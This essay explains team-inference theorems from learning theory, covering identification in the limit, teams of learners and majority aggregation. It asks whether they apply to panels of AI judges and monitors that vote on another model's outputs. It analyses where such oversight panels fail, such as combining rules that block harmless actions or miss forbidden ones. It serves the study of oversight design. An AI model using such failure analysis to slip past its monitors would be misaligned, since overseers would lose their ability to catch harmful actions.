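# What team inference theorems say about panels of AI overseers

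## Learning in the limit, teams of learners and panels of AI overseers

Team inference is a branch of computability theory that studies groups of learning algorithms. All members of a group read the same data about an unknown object, and each tries to work out a complete description of it. The group succeeds if enough members do, and the successful members may differ from one object to the next. *The power of pluralism for automatic program synthesis* (Smith, 1982) was the first extensive study of such groups. Later theorems establish when a group can learn what no single algorithm can, sometimes in terms of the exact fraction of members required to succeed.

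AI developers often ask several models to judge another model's output and then combine the verdicts, usually by a vote, hoping to catch errors that a single judge would miss. Whether the theorems about teams of learners are relevant to these panels of judges is an open question, and stating it precisely takes some care.

### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold proposed the underlying model of learning in 1967. A learner, which is an algorithm, receives examples from an unknown target one at a time. After each example, it outputs a guess, which is a full description of the target. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), a set of Berkeley lecture notes, gives a simple case. A teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind and reveals that 6 belongs to it. The learner guesses the set that contains only 6. The teacher then reveals 18, and the learner switches to the multiples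 of 6. It keeps that guess after seeing 60, which fits. The next number is 14, which is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers. It keeps that guess after seeing 1002.

The teacher never says whether a guess is right. If the target is the set of even numbers, the learner has been right since its fourth guess and will stay right, but it cannot tell from the data when it became right. If the target is the even numbers plus 7, the learner is wrong and will find out when 7 appears, perhaps after a million steps. If the target is the even numbers without 8, the learner is wrong and will never find out, because every number the teacher can show fits the guess. Shafer compares this to science, where observations can contradict a hypothesis but never prove it.

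Gold's criterion of success is that the learner settles, after finitely many changes of mind, on one correct description and keeps it. There is no deadline and no limit on the number of wrong guesses before that point. What makes the criterion hard to meet is that the learner has to cope with a whole class of possible targets, in whatever order the examples come. (With only one possible target, it could guess that target from the start.)

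Some classes are easy to learn. If the target may be any finite set, the learner can guess exactly the numbers it has seen so far. Once the last member has appeared, the guess is right and stops changing. If the target contains every whole number except one, the learner can guess that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. This guess eventually settles on the right number, because every smaller number appears sooner or later. But Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains all the finite sets and even one infinite set. To succeed on the infinite set, the learner must at some point commit to it after seeing only finitely many numbers. If the target is actually the finite set of just those numbers, and the teacher keeps repeating them, the learner never gets a reason to change its guess.

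Gold's criterion is abbreviated EX, for "explanatory". Behaviourally correct identification, or BC, is weaker. It requires every guess to be correct from some point on, but the guesses may keep changing in wording. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) calls EX and BC arguably the two most basic criteria in the field. The two criteria differ because guesses are computer programs. Infinitely many programs do the same job, and no algorithm can determine in general whether two given programs are equivalent. A BC learner may therefore keep replacing one correct program with another without being able to tell that the two are equivalent.

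One-shot learning, or FIN (for "finite"), is stricter than EX. The learner may read as much data as it likes, but it makes a single, final guess, which must be correct. Consider the functions that equal zero everywhere except at finitely many inputs. An EX learner can learn this class by guessing the non-zero values seen so far, with zeros elsewhere, and its guess is correct once it has seen every non-zero value. A one-shot learner cannot learn the class. If it reads only zeros, it must at some point guess the zero function, since that is one of the possible targets. But another function in the class agrees with everything it has read up to then and takes the value 1 at the very next input, so the learner would make the same guess for that function and be wrong.

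### Whole graphs and positive data

The target in this example is a function, and the learner eventually sees its whole graph, meaning every input paired with its output. Anyone who reads that f(5) = 12 also knows that f(5) is not 13. As Jain and Sharma point out in *Computational Limits on Team Identification of Languages*, a graph therefore contains negative information implicitly.

In Gold's number game, by contrast, the target is a language, which in this field means any set of numbers or strings that a program can list. The learner gets only positive data, meaning a listing of the set's members in any order, possibly with repetitions. It is never told that something is outside the set, so if 8 has not appeared yet, the learner cannot tell whether 8 does not belong or the listing has not reached it.

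Some classes that no learner can handle from positive data become easy if the teacher also labels non-members. One example is the class containing all finite sets and the set of all whole numbers. The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until some number is labelled as outside the set, and from then on guesses the set of numbers labelled so far as inside.

### Teams and probabilistic learners

An [m,n] team consists of n learners that read the same data. It succeeds on a target if at least m of the learners do, and on a class if it succeeds on every target in the class. Its success ratio is m divided by n. One can define teams for EX, BC or FIN, and for either functions or languages. Jain and Sharma, who credit the idea to John Case, allow the successful members to vary from target to target, and even between listings of the same language.

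A [1,2] team shows why this freedom matters. Let the target be either the set of all whole numbers or that set with exactly one number missing. The first member always guesses "all whole numbers". The second always guesses that the smallest number not yet seen is the missing one. If a number is missing, the second member eventually finds it. If none is missing, the first member is right from the start, while the second keeps changing its guess forever. So whichever target it is, one member succeeds. Charikar and colleagues use the same pair of strategies, with the integers in place of the whole numbers, and prove that no single learner can identify the class with one guess at a time. In their setting, which they call list identification, one learner outputs a list of both guesses and succeeds if, from some point on, at least one guess in the list is always correct.

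A probabilistic learner is an algorithm that can also flip coins. It identifies a target with probability p if its guesses meet the criterion with probability at least p. Every [m,n] team yields such a learner with p = m/n, by an argument that Ambainis, in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, gives in a single line:

1. Before the first example arrives, pick one of the n members uniformly at random, and output that member's guesses from then on.
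2. On any target in the class at least m of the n members succeed, so the pick succeeds with probability at least m/n.

The learner must draw only once. If it drew a new member at every step, and one member of the team were wrong for good, it would draw that member infinitely often with probability 1 and fail even the lenient BC criterion. A success probability of two thirds here means that the learner has a two-in-three chance of being right forever after some point, not that two thirds of its guesses are right. The reverse question, whether a team can imitate any probabilistic learner, is much harder, and Jain and Sharma show that the answer for languages differs from the answer for functions.

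The definition of a team does not require anyone to combine the members' guesses or to know which member has succeeded. Jain and Sharma admit that not knowing who succeeded seems to "rob team identification of any possible utility", and respond with hypothetical situations in which it is enough that some member succeeds.

An older and different model is closer to a panel. In *Aggregating Inductive Expertise*, Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1986) imagine a laboratory director who receives theories from three scientists working on the same data without consulting each other. She must form her own theory, and she succeeds if she settles on a correct one whenever at least two of the scientists do. Counting votes will not always work, because two scientists may state the same theory differently and she may be unable to recognise that it is the same. Osherson and colleagues state that their problem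 is only indirectly related to Smith's, in which nobody has to merge theories and majorities play no part.

### Panels of AI overseers

An AI overseer is a model that judges what another model writes or does. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the overseer a judge when it scores outputs during training and a monitor when it watches the system in deployment. Having people review everything would cost too much, and a limited review would miss rare failures, which may be the harmful ones. A cheaper model can review far more cases, though DeepMind's researchers concede that it will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the system it watches.

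A panel is several overseers judging the same case. Verga and colleagues made an early proposal for such panels in 2024. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that they found panels of smaller, diverse models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's own measurements go against the hope behind such panels, which is that models from different companies, trained on different data, make different mistakes, so that the majority outvotes each model when it errs.

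Panels are now a standard feature of evaluation software. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer can list several grader models, and each grades the answer independently. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading* documentation, a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. If the software cannot parse a grader's reply, it drops that vote but keeps the same threshold. With three graders and one unreadable reply, the remaining two must agree or the case goes unscored.

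A comparable tool, described in Microsoft's *Grader* documentation, lets the user choose between the mean of the judges' scores, the median, a majority vote and the minimum, under which any single judge can fail the output. The tool drops judges that crash and decides on the rest. Suppose that one of three judges crashes, another passes an output with a score of 0.9 and the last fails it with 0.4. Microsoft's majority rule treats this as a tie, falls back on the average of 0.65 and, at the default threshold of 0.5, passes the output. Inspect's default rule would give no grade for one pass and one fail. Anyone who reports "a majority of three models" has made choices about how to handle crashes and ties, even if they don't mention them.

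Other organisations merge scores instead of votes. Google DeepMind (2024) used one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to grade answers on its FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, and averaged the results. The industry consortium MLCommons built the grader for its AILuminate safety benchmark by combining several open safety evaluators.

Research papers use panels in much the same way, and some report how often the members agree. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on restoring safety behaviour in fine-tuned models, used three judge models to score about 280,000 responses and based all its headline results on the majority label. All three judges agreed on only about 22% of the responses. Three fair coins land the same way 25% of the time, so 22% would be poor agreement on any question with two possible labels. *The Hitchhiker's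 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual, recommends treating a unanimous verdict as high-confidence and a two-to-one split as medium-confidence. By that standard, most of those labels would fall short of high confidence. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses a committee that accepts a piece of database code only when every judge does, rather than when a majority does. This works like Microsoft's minimum rule, because one refusal is enough to block the code.

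### From learners to overseers

To apply the theorems to such panels, we have to decide which parts of a panel correspond to the target, the data and the guess. The mapping below is a proposal, and all conclusions about oversight that rest on it are inferences from the theorems rather than part of them.

| Team inference | Panel of AI overseers |
|---|---|
| Target | The true standard of acceptable behaviour, as a rule covering every possible case |
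| Data | Examples that bear on the standard |
| Positive data | Examples of acceptable behaviour only, such as an archive of approved outputs |
| Guess | An overseer's standing criterion: how it would judge any case put to it |
| Success of one learner | The overseer comes to hold the right criterion and keeps it |
| Success of an [m,n] team | At least m of n overseers come to hold the right criterion |
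| No counterpart in the definition | The combining rule, such as a majority vote |

A learner's guess describes the whole target, so its counterpart in the table has to be a criterion that covers all cases, including those nobody has looked at yet. Comparing a guess with a verdict on one output would seem more natural, but it would make team success worthless. If one overseer passes everything and another rejects everything, one of the two is right in each case, yet their verdicts don't show which outputs are good.

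The [1,2] team described earlier can serve as a toy panel. The numbers stand for actions an AI agent might take. The true standard either permits every action or forbids exactly one, and the overseers see only examples of permitted actions. One overseer passes everything. The other flags the first action, in some fixed order, that it has not yet seen among the permitted ones. Whatever the standard is, one overseer ends up with the right criterion. But if the developers stop any action that either overseer flags, and everything is in fact permitted, there will always be some harmless action that the panel would block. If they stop an action only when both overseers flag it, they will never stop anything, including a forbidden action. So the team succeeds in the sense of the theorems, but neither of these obvious combining rules produces a panel that gets both kinds of standard right.

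Nobody appears to have published this translation, or any other application of team inference to AI oversight. Charikar and colleagues provide a recent study of teams, but it concerns language identification. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) is the most similar work on oversight. It gives a formal theory of what an evaluator cannot certify because the verdict depends on distinctions it cannot draw, however small the gap in ability between it and the system under test. Its related-work section covers earlier models of oversight as a game between players of unequal capability, and measurements of how judges fail. Smith's teams of learners are a different mathematical object, and their limits come from computability.

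Someone who accepts the translation, at least provisionally, can read the theorems in three ways. They may support panels, because for some classes of standards a team of different overseers can cover every case while no single overseer can. They may weaken the case for majority voting, because once a large enough share of the members is guaranteed to succeed, one learner can succeed wherever the team does. Or they may hardly apply, because they concern idealised learners with endless data, whereas a real panel consists of a few trained models, often with similar blind spots, that must judge the case in front of them now.

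## The view that a panel can cover what no single overseer can

The case for panels starts from the fact that two classes of targets can each be learnable even though no single learner can learn both. Lenore and Manuel Blum (1975) and Jānis Bārzdiņš proved this for computable functions, meaning functions that some program calculates, and the result is often called the non-union theorem. Jain and Sharma regard it as a fundamental limit on general-purpose learning devices and as a reason to study teams. Two learners can cover both classes by taking one each.

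### Self-describing functions

One of the two classes is the earlier example, the functions that equal zero at all but finitely many inputs. An EX learner can identify this class.

The other class consists of the self-describing functions. Programs can be numbered, so a function's value can also be the number of a program. A function f is self-describing if program number f(0) computes f. A learner for this class reads f(0), outputs it as its guess and can ignore all later values.

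*Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) shows that every computable function has a self-describing version, with the same values moved along by one place and the number of a program for the new function in front. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, by which any mechanical rule for rewriting programs leaves at least one program computing the same function as before. For any computable function h, consider a rule that turns program number j into a program that outputs j at input 0 and then h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. Some program i computes the same function as its rewritten version, so it outputs its own number first and then the values of h.

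Suppose that a single learner succeeds on both classes. Balbach (2025), in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, derives a contradiction in a proof that a computer has checked. For every number j, he uses the learner itself to build a function g, one stretch of values at a time:

1. Set g(0) = j.
2. Imagine that the values fixed so far continue with zeros forever. The imagined function is zero almost everywhere, so the learner must succeed on it. After enough zeros, its guesses will therefore output 0 at the next input.
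3. Add zeros until the learner's current guess does output 0 at the next input. Make the value there 1. The guess is now wrong about g.
4. Go back to step 2 with the longer list of values.

If the values so far are j, 0, 0 and the learner's guess at that point outputs 0 at input 3, then g(3) = 1. A guess is a program that may run forever at the next input without giving any output, so the procedure runs the guesses for different numbers of added zeros side by side, a few steps at a time, rather than waiting for each to finish. It stops at the first guess that outputs 0, and Step 2 guarantees that there will be one.

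So g is computable, and the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses about it. This is not yet a contradiction, because g contains infinitely many ones and need not be self-describing. But a mechanical rule turns j into a program for g, so by the recursion theorem there is a j for which program j itself computes g. Since g(0) = j, this g is self-describing, and the learner's infinitely many wrong guesses contradict the assumption that it succeeds on such functions.

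A learner that makes infinitely many wrong guesses fails under BC as well as EX. A learner whose guesses always fit the data seen so far must change its guess infinitely often, because each new 1 contradicts its latest guess. It also cannot rely on f(0) as the number of a program for f, because a function that is zero almost everywhere may begin with 7 even though program 7 computes a different function.

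A [1,2] team can learn the two classes together. One member outputs f(0), the other assumes that all remaining values are zero, and for every function in either class at least one of them is right. Jain and Sharma, in *On Aggregating Teams of Learning Machines*, credit Smith with the theorem that a [1,2] team can learn more than any single learner, under both EX and BC. Smith also proved that for every n, some [1,n+1] team can learn a class that no [1,n] team can. So no finite team can learn all computable functions, because if one did, a larger team could not learn anything more.

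### Integers with a few numbers missing

With positive data, the same effect occurs in much plainer classes than the self-describing functions, which might seem to exist only to make the proof work. In one such class, from Charikar and colleagues' version of the earlier [1,2] example, the target is either all the integers or all the integers except one. Two guesses at a time are enough for this class.

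A hostile teacher who chooses the data while watching the learner shows why one guess at a time is not enough. She lists the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, but holds back 5. If she did this forever, the target would be the integers without 5, so the learner must eventually guess that set. When it does, she shows the earliest number in her order that she has not yet shown, and picks a different unseen number to hold back from then on. She has shown only finitely many numbers, and they all fit the new target. The learner must eventually guess this target too, and then she switches again.

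Every switch releases the earliest number not yet shown, so she eventually shows every integer. The target was therefore the set of all integers, and the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

Dana Angluin found the general condition behind this failure in 1980. As *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) states it, a single learner can identify a class from positive data exactly when every language in the class has a finite "tell-tale". A finite subset of a language L is a tell-tale if no other language in the class both contains it and lies wholly inside L. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can safely guess L, because the target cannot be a smaller language inside L. The set of all integers has no tell-tale in this class, because any finite set of integers leaves out some number, and the integers without that number contain the whole finite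 set.

*On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives an even simpler pair of classes. One contains only the set of all positive integers, so a learner can guess that set without looking at the data. The other contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and a learner can always guess the set that ends at the largest number seen. No single learner can identify both classes together, because any finite collection of positive integers fits inside one of the finite sets.

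Now suppose the target can be missing zero, one or two integers. If a learner with two guesses reserves one for "all integers", its other guess has to cover both remaining cases. A guess that names only the first unseen number as missing will be wrong when two are missing, and a guess that names the first two will be wrong when only one is missing, because the extra number will always turn up later.

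Charikar and colleagues prove that no cleverer strategy helps. Their hostile teacher proceeds as follows:

1. List the integers until one of the two guesses is "all integers".
2. Hold back an unseen number i and list the others until one guess is "all except i". If the other guess is no longer "all integers", go back to step 1.
3. If it still is, hold back another unseen number j as well, and continue until one guess is "all except i and j". There is now room for only one of the two earlier guesses. If "all integers" has gone, return to step 1. If "all except i" has gone, return to step 2 with the same i, and release j.

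Whenever the teacher goes back, she resumes with the earliest number she is now free to show. The learner fails in each of three cases. If one of the steps never ends, she is listing a target that the learner never guesses again. If every step ends and she returns to step 1 infinitely often, she shows all the integers, and "all integers" is missing from the guesses infinitely often. Otherwise, from some point on she returns only to step 2, with i fixed. She then shows every integer except i, and "all except i" is missing from the guesses infinitely often.

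When at most one number could be missing, the teacher knew from the start that she would defeat the learner on the full set. But here, the target that defeats the learner depends on how the learner reacts, and it may not be settled at any finite stage of the contest.

A third guess solves the problem, because there is then one guess for each possible number of missing integers (zero, one or two). Charikar and colleagues show that if up to k integers may be missing, k+1 guesses are enough and k are not. If any finite number may be missing, no finite number of guesses is enough.

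### When k guesses are enough

In these examples, each guess covers one kind of target. More generally, suppose the languages in a class can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Charikar and colleagues prove that a learner with k guesses can identify the class exactly when it splits into k parts, each of which some learner can identify with one guess.

Such a split is sufficient. We can run one learner for each part on the same data and output their guesses as a list. The target belongs to one of the parts, so the learner for that part will eventually be right.

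The converse is more surprising, because a list seems more flexible than a set of specialists. The learner can choose all the entries together, and the correct guess can be the first entry at one step and the second at the next. Charikar and colleagues generalise Angluin's condition to show that this flexibility never extends the range of learnable classes. For two guesses, the generalised condition allows smaller languages inside a language L to contain L's tell-tale, provided that each of those smaller languages has a tell-tale in Angluin's original sense.

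This also shows how to use the two guesses. The learner's first guess is the earliest language in the numbering that fits the data and whose tell-tale has appeared. In the long run, this guess is either the target or a larger language that contains it. The learner then repeats the search among the later languages that lie inside the first guess and contain the first guess's tell-tale. These languages have ordinary tell-tales, so the second guess will be correct if the first is too large.

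The same condition splits the class into two groups. A language goes into the second group if it lies inside a larger language of the class and contains that language's tell-tale. All others go into the first. One guess is enough for each group, because within the first group no language can be confused with a larger one in this way, and every language in the second has an ordinary tell-tale. For example, when at most one integer may be missing, the first group can be the full set alone, and the second all the sets missing one integer. For more guesses, Charikar and colleagues repeat the sorting on the languages left over.

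They describe a learner with k guesses as equivalent, under BC, to a [1,k] team whose members may communicate. If we set aside limits on computing power, their theorem also implies that communication does not let the team learn any additional class. We can assign one part of the class to each member, and the member responsible for the target's part will succeed without hearing from the others.

### Limits on computation and missing information

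In both examples, a team of two beats any learner working alone, but for different reasons. The difference matters for whether more capable models will make panels unnecessary.

For functions, under EX and BC, a team's advantage comes from limits on computation. If a learner could find out, for any program and any input, whether the program ever gives an answer and what the answer is, it could handle both classes in the non-union theorem by guessing program f(0) until that program fails to match a value seen so far, then switching to "zeros from here on". Such a learner could in fact identify every computable function, so a team could add nothing. It would go through all programs in a fixed order and guess the first one that gives the right answer at every input seen so far. A wrong program gives a wrong answer, or none, at some input, and drops out when the data reach that input. Only finitely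 many programs come before the first correct one, so the learner eventually settles on it.

No algorithm can follow these rules, because it cannot always tell a slow program from one that will never return an output. A learner waiting for program f(0) may wait forever, or may give up on a correct program just before it returns its output.

One remedy is to consider only programs from a list in which every program is known to give an answer at every input. Zeugmann and Zilles show that no algorithm can produce such a list that covers all computable functions. For any such list an algorithm produces, the function whose value at x is one more than the output of program x at x is computable but differs from every function on the list. They also show that such a list can cover the functions that are zero almost everywhere but not the self-describing functions. If both classes could be covered,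 one could merge the two lists by alternating between them, as Balbach notes, and a single learner could search the merged list.

With positive data, a team's advantage over a single learner comes from missing information. Charikar and colleagues do not require their learners to be algorithms, and the hostile teacher still wins because she only has to see their guesses. The construction of g, by contrast, runs the learner as a program, so it does not work against a learner that no program can imitate.

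More computing power therefore doesn't help with the missing integers, but better data would. If the teacher also labelled the numbers that are outside the target, one learner could guess "all integers except those labelled as outside so far". It would succeed even when any finite number of integers may be missing, a class that defeats every finite list on positive data. (In ordinary classification, where examples carry labels, a list of guesses adds nothing to what one learner can do.)

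One-shot learning is an exception to the rule that unlimited computing power makes teams of function learners unnecessary. Ambainis reports a theorem by Martin Kummer that, for every n, some [1,n+1] team of one-shot learners without an oracle can learn a class that no [1,n] team can learn even with one. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can settle. As in the earlier example of functions that are zero almost everywhere, a lone one-shot learner may have to commit while it is still seeing zeros, and no amount of computing power can reveal what comes next. Balbach shows that two learners can divide the work for a smaller class. One outputs the zero function at once, and the other waits for a single 1.

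### Specialised overseers

If learners are translated into overseers as proposed, these theorems are the best theoretical support for panels. Suppose several overseers learn a standard from an archive of approved actions, and the standard may forbid no actions, one or two. For any single overseer, however capable, there is a standard and an order of examples on which it never settles on the right criterion. But if three specialists each assume a different number of forbidden actions, one of them will always settle on the right criterion. This claim about overseers is an inference from the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, and it holds only to the extent that the archive resembles positive data.

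The functions suggest a looser analogy for panels that receive labelled verdicts. The learner that outputs f(0) trusts the description supplied with the target, while its partner ignores the description and extrapolates from the record. Similarly, one overseer could assume that the developer's written policy is the true standard, and another could assume that it is unreliable and work only from past verdicts. A single overseer could replace both by following the policy until a past verdict contradicts it, if the policy gives a clear answer in every case. But the non-union theorem depends on descriptions that sometimes give no answer, however long one works on them, so the data never refute them. How often real policies are like this is an empirical question.

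In both settings, a panel helps because its members start from different assumptions. Several copies of one deterministic learner make the same guesses on the same data, so together they cover only what one of them covers. An extra member is useful only if it handles standards that the existing members miss. By the theorem about splitting a class, a panel needs as many members as there are separately learnable parts in the class of possible standards. For some classes that number is infinite. For example, if a standard can forbid any finite number of actions and the overseers see only permitted ones, no finite panel can learn every possible standard.

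Even when a panel covers every standard, this means only that one of its members eventually holds the right criterion. That would be enough in one of Jain and Sharma's hypothetical situations, where a team of learners receives radio signals from an intelligent species elsewhere in space. Each learner guesses the grammar of the language and transmits replies based on its guess. If one of them is right, the two species are in contact, even if nobody on Earth knows which guess was right.

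The closest case in oversight is probably a search for faults in which people check every report. One overseer with the right criterion can alert them to a fault, and they lose only the time it takes to dismiss wrong reports from the others. Wrong guesses can do more harm if the overseers act on them directly. Jain and Sharma acknowledge that a learner with a wrong grammar might send messages that interfere with those of the successful one, since a string that means "baby milk powder factory" in one language could mean "ammunition storage" in another. They leave such harm out of their model because they have no formal way to handle it. An overseer with the wrong criterion can do similar damage if it can block actions, as in the toy panel that would always stop some harmless action.

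## The view that a reliable majority adds nothing one learner lacks

The teams described so far need only one member to succeed on each target. A reliable majority vote needs more than half to succeed on each target, though not necessarily the same members each time. If a team meets this condition and the targets are functions, a single learner can also succeed on all of them, under both EX and BC. In that case, there is no theoretical reason to use a team.

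### Probabilities and team sizes

This result grew out of work on learners that flip coins. Pitt (1984), in *Characterization of Probabilistic Inference*, proved that as the required probability of success falls, the collection of learnable classes of functions grows in steps, at the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If p is greater than 1/(n+1) and at most 1/n, a probabilistic learner can identify with probability p exactly the classes that a [1,n] team can identify. The theorem, which Pitt set out at length in 1989, covers both EX and BC.

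For p = 0.51, n is 1, so the team is a single ordinary learner that uses no randomness. Requiring success with probability 0.99 instead of 0.51 therefore rules out no classes. At exactly 0.5, the equivalent is a team of two, which can learn more classes than one learner can. A probability of 0.4 also corresponds to a team of two, and 0.3 to a team of three.

One half of the theorem is the random draw described earlier, which turns any team into a probabilistic learner. The other half replaces a learner that flips coins with learners that do not. For BC and a probability above 1/2, the argument is short. Assume that the learner flips one coin per example. Its replacement does the following after each example:

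1. List every possible sequence of coin flips up to this point, and work out which program the learner would output after each sequence.
2. Output a program that runs all of these programs side by side on any given input, waits until more than half of them have returned the same value, and returns that value.

Suppose the learner succeeds with probability 0.6. Its successful runs become correct at different times, but after some point more than half of all runs are permanently correct. From then on, more than half of the listed programs compute the target, so the new program returns the right value on every input. The list grows with each example, which changes the new program's text, so this argument works for BC but not for EX.

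For larger n, a counting argument suggests why n members are enough. At most n different functions can each account for more than 1/(n+1) of the runs, so a team of n could assign one member to each. Kinber and Zeugmann's *One-Sided Error Probabilistic Inductive Inference and Reliable Frequency Identification* (1991) describes the more complicated full proof, in which each member of Pitt's team builds the tree of possible coin flips level by level and inspects every branch at the latest level to look for its next guess.

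Kinber and Zeugmann also report an equivalence with a model that Karlis Podnieks introduced in 1974, in which a learner that makes no random choices may go on making mistakes forever as long as a certain fraction of its guesses are right in the long run. A learner that is right at least 1/n of the time can learn exactly what a [1,n] team can. Outputting the team members' guesses in rotation produces such a learner. For n = 1, the equivalence implies that if some learner is right 51% of the time on every function in a class, another learner can identify the same class and eventually stop making mistakes.

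### When several members must succeed

Pitt and Smith (1987), in *Probability and plurality for aggregations of learning machines*, extended the theorem to teams in which more than one member must succeed. For functions, an [m,n] team has the same power as a [1,k] team, where k is n/m rounded down. The rule follows from Pitt's theorem:

1. By the same random draw, the team yields a probabilistic learner that succeeds with probability m/n.
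2. Since k is n/m rounded down, m/n is greater than 1/(k+1) and at most 1/k. By Pitt's theorem, a [1,k] team can learn whatever this probabilistic learner can.
3. Conversely, start with a [1,k] team and make m copies of each member. That takes mk learners, which is at most n, and the remaining places can go to learners that do nothing useful. Whenever one of the original members succeeds, so do all m of its copies.

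If at least five members of a team of nine must succeed, one learner can replace the team, because 9/5 is 1.8, which rounds down to 1. The same is true if six or more must succeed. If only four must succeed, 9/4 is 2.25, which rounds down to 2, so the team has the power of a [1,2] team. Requiring three, two or one successes gives the team the power of a [1,3], [1,4] or [1,9] team, respectively. These teams differ in power because, by Smith's theorem, each extra member of a [1,n] team makes more classes learnable.

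The number k is also the number of separate groups of m learners that fit into the team. Nine learners can form two separate groups of four, which may hold different theories, and a head count would not favour either. Any two groups of five from the nine must share a member. Team size alone makes no difference, since a team of 900 with 500 successful members is no more powerful than one learner.

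### Merging the programs of a majority

Osherson and colleagues prove the majority case under EX directly, without coins, by giving a procedure that the laboratory director could follow. Call her three scientists A, B and C, and suppose that at least two of them settle on a correct program for the target function. She proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the pair A and B.
2. After each new example, check whether either member of the pair has changed their guess. Also run their two programs for a few more steps, on more and more inputs, to see whether they ever return different values for the same input.
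3. If a guess has changed or the programs have contradicted each other, move on to the next pair, in the order A and B, B and C, A and C, and then round again.
4. Output a program that runs the current pair's two programs side by side and returns the first value that either one produces.

Suppose A and C are the successful scientists. Once both have settled, their programs never change or contradict each other, so if the director reaches this pair again, she will stay with it. She may instead stay for good with another pair, such as A and B. Then B has also settled, and B's program never contradicts A's. B's program can still fail by running forever on some inputs, but it can't give a wrong value, because that would eventually contradict A's. Since A's program gives the right value everywhere, the merged program does too.

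For example, suppose the target doubles every number. A's program does this correctly, while B's doubles the even numbers and never stops on odd ones. The merged program doubles every number. The director needs only the scientists' guesses, so she doesn't have to look at the data or know that B's program is faulty.

The procedure also works for larger teams. If at least five of nine learners succeed, the director goes through the 126 possible groups of five. Any group she stays with contains at least one successful learner, because only four can fail. If only four of nine succeed, a group of four may be stable and free of contradictions yet contain no correct program.

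The director never counts votes, but keeps a pair together because their theories are compatible at every input, including inputs that have not yet appeared in the data. A panel that votes on one output compares verdicts on that output alone, so two overseers may agree about it while holding criteria that differ on many other cases. The replacement for Pitt's probabilistic learner does take a vote at each input, but the vote is right everywhere only because more than half of the programs are right everywhere.

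Simpler methods of combining three learners do not always work, even for functions. Osherson and colleagues prove that the director cannot always succeed by adopting one of the scientists' current guesses, even if she knows exactly how each scientist works. In the doubling example, she would have to tell which of the two programs runs forever on odd numbers, and no algorithm can do this in general.

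The director also cannot rely only on the three scientists' latest guesses. Suppose program a returns zero on every input, and b is another program that returns a value on every input. One scientist always guesses a, another always guesses b, and the third alternates between them. If a and b are equivalent, the first two scientists are right about the zero function, so the director must settle on a single answer. She must therefore respond the same way to the guesses a, b, a and a, b, b.

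But if a and b compute different functions, her responses to the guesses a, b, a and to the guesses a, b, b must differ. The first set might come from three scientists who never change their minds, two of whom are right about the zero function, and the second from three such scientists facing b's function. Comparing her responses would therefore reveal whether a and b are equivalent, which no algorithm can determine in general. The pair-by-pair procedure avoids this problem because it tracks who has changed their guess.

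Osherson and colleagues show that no rule for combining the learners into one can always settle on a correct program as early as the majority does. They also consider a more lenient criterion, which allows a program to be wrong on finitely many inputs. Under this criterion, a rule can still merge the majority into one learner, but no rule can always be as accurate as the most accurate member.

Their example uses functions f for which program f(0) is wrong on at most one input. Two members output program f(0) unchanged. The third assumes that the program contains exactly one error and looks for the correction. For every such function, at least one member ends up with an error-free program. A combining rule that always matched the best member would therefore give a single learner that identifies all these functions exactly, but John Case and Carl Smith had proved that no such learner exists.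 So a merged majority can lose a correction that only one member has made.

### Cut-offs for other kinds of learning

For functions, one learner can always replace a team whose success ratio is above 1/2, but not always a team whose ratio is exactly 1/2. Jain and Sharma call this cut-off the aggregation ratio and collect its values for several kinds of learning. When learners see only positive data, the cut-off depends on how strictly they must settle on a single program. Besides EX and BC, Jain and Sharma consider learners that may alternate forever between a limited number of correct programs.

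| Data | What each learner must do | Aggregation cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph of a function | Settle on one correct program (EX) | 1/2 |
| Whole graph of a function | Eventually output only correct programs (BC) | 1/2 |
| Positive data | Settle on one correct program (EX) | 2/3 |
| Positive data | Alternate between at most two correct programs | 5/6 |
| Positive data | Alternate among any finite number of correct programs | 1/2 |
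| Positive data | Eventually output only correct programs (BC) | 1/2 |

(One-shot learning of functions has a cut-off of 2/3.)

The director's procedure fails on positive data because she can no longer spot contradictions. If A's program has listed the number 8 and B's has not, B's program may be slow and list it later.

One learner can still replace the team if more than two thirds of the members succeed. The learner follows the m members of an [m,n] team that have gone longest without changing their guess. Eventually this becomes a fixed group whose guesses have all settled. At most n − m members of the team are wrong, which is less than half of the group if m/n is above 2/3. The learner can therefore succeed by guessing a program that lists a number when more than half of the group's programs have listed it.

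For instance, if three of four members succeed, the settled group has three members and at most one of them is wrong. If only two of three succeed, the settled pair may have one right and one wrong member, and a vote can end in a tie. Some [2,3] teams learn classes that no single learner can. Under BC, the guesses do not have to settle, so one can take the same kind of vote among all members' latest guesses, which gives the right language whenever more than half of the members are right.

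A learner that may alternate between correct programs can also test the settled guesses against the data. Jain and Sharma score each program by the largest number s such that the program has already listed everything in the first s examples, and everything it listed in its first s steps has already appeared in the data. The score grows without limit if the program is correct and stops growing if it is wrong, because a wrong program either misses a number in the target or lists one outside it.

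The learner follows a majority-sized group of team members that has settled, and it always outputs the program with the highest score. Eventually it outputs only correct programs, but it may never settle on one, since two correct programs can keep overtaking each other in score. One learner that alternates between at most two correct programs can therefore replace any [2,3] team of EX learners. For larger majorities, the single learner may need to alternate among more programs, and if any finite number is allowed, the cut-off falls to 1/2.

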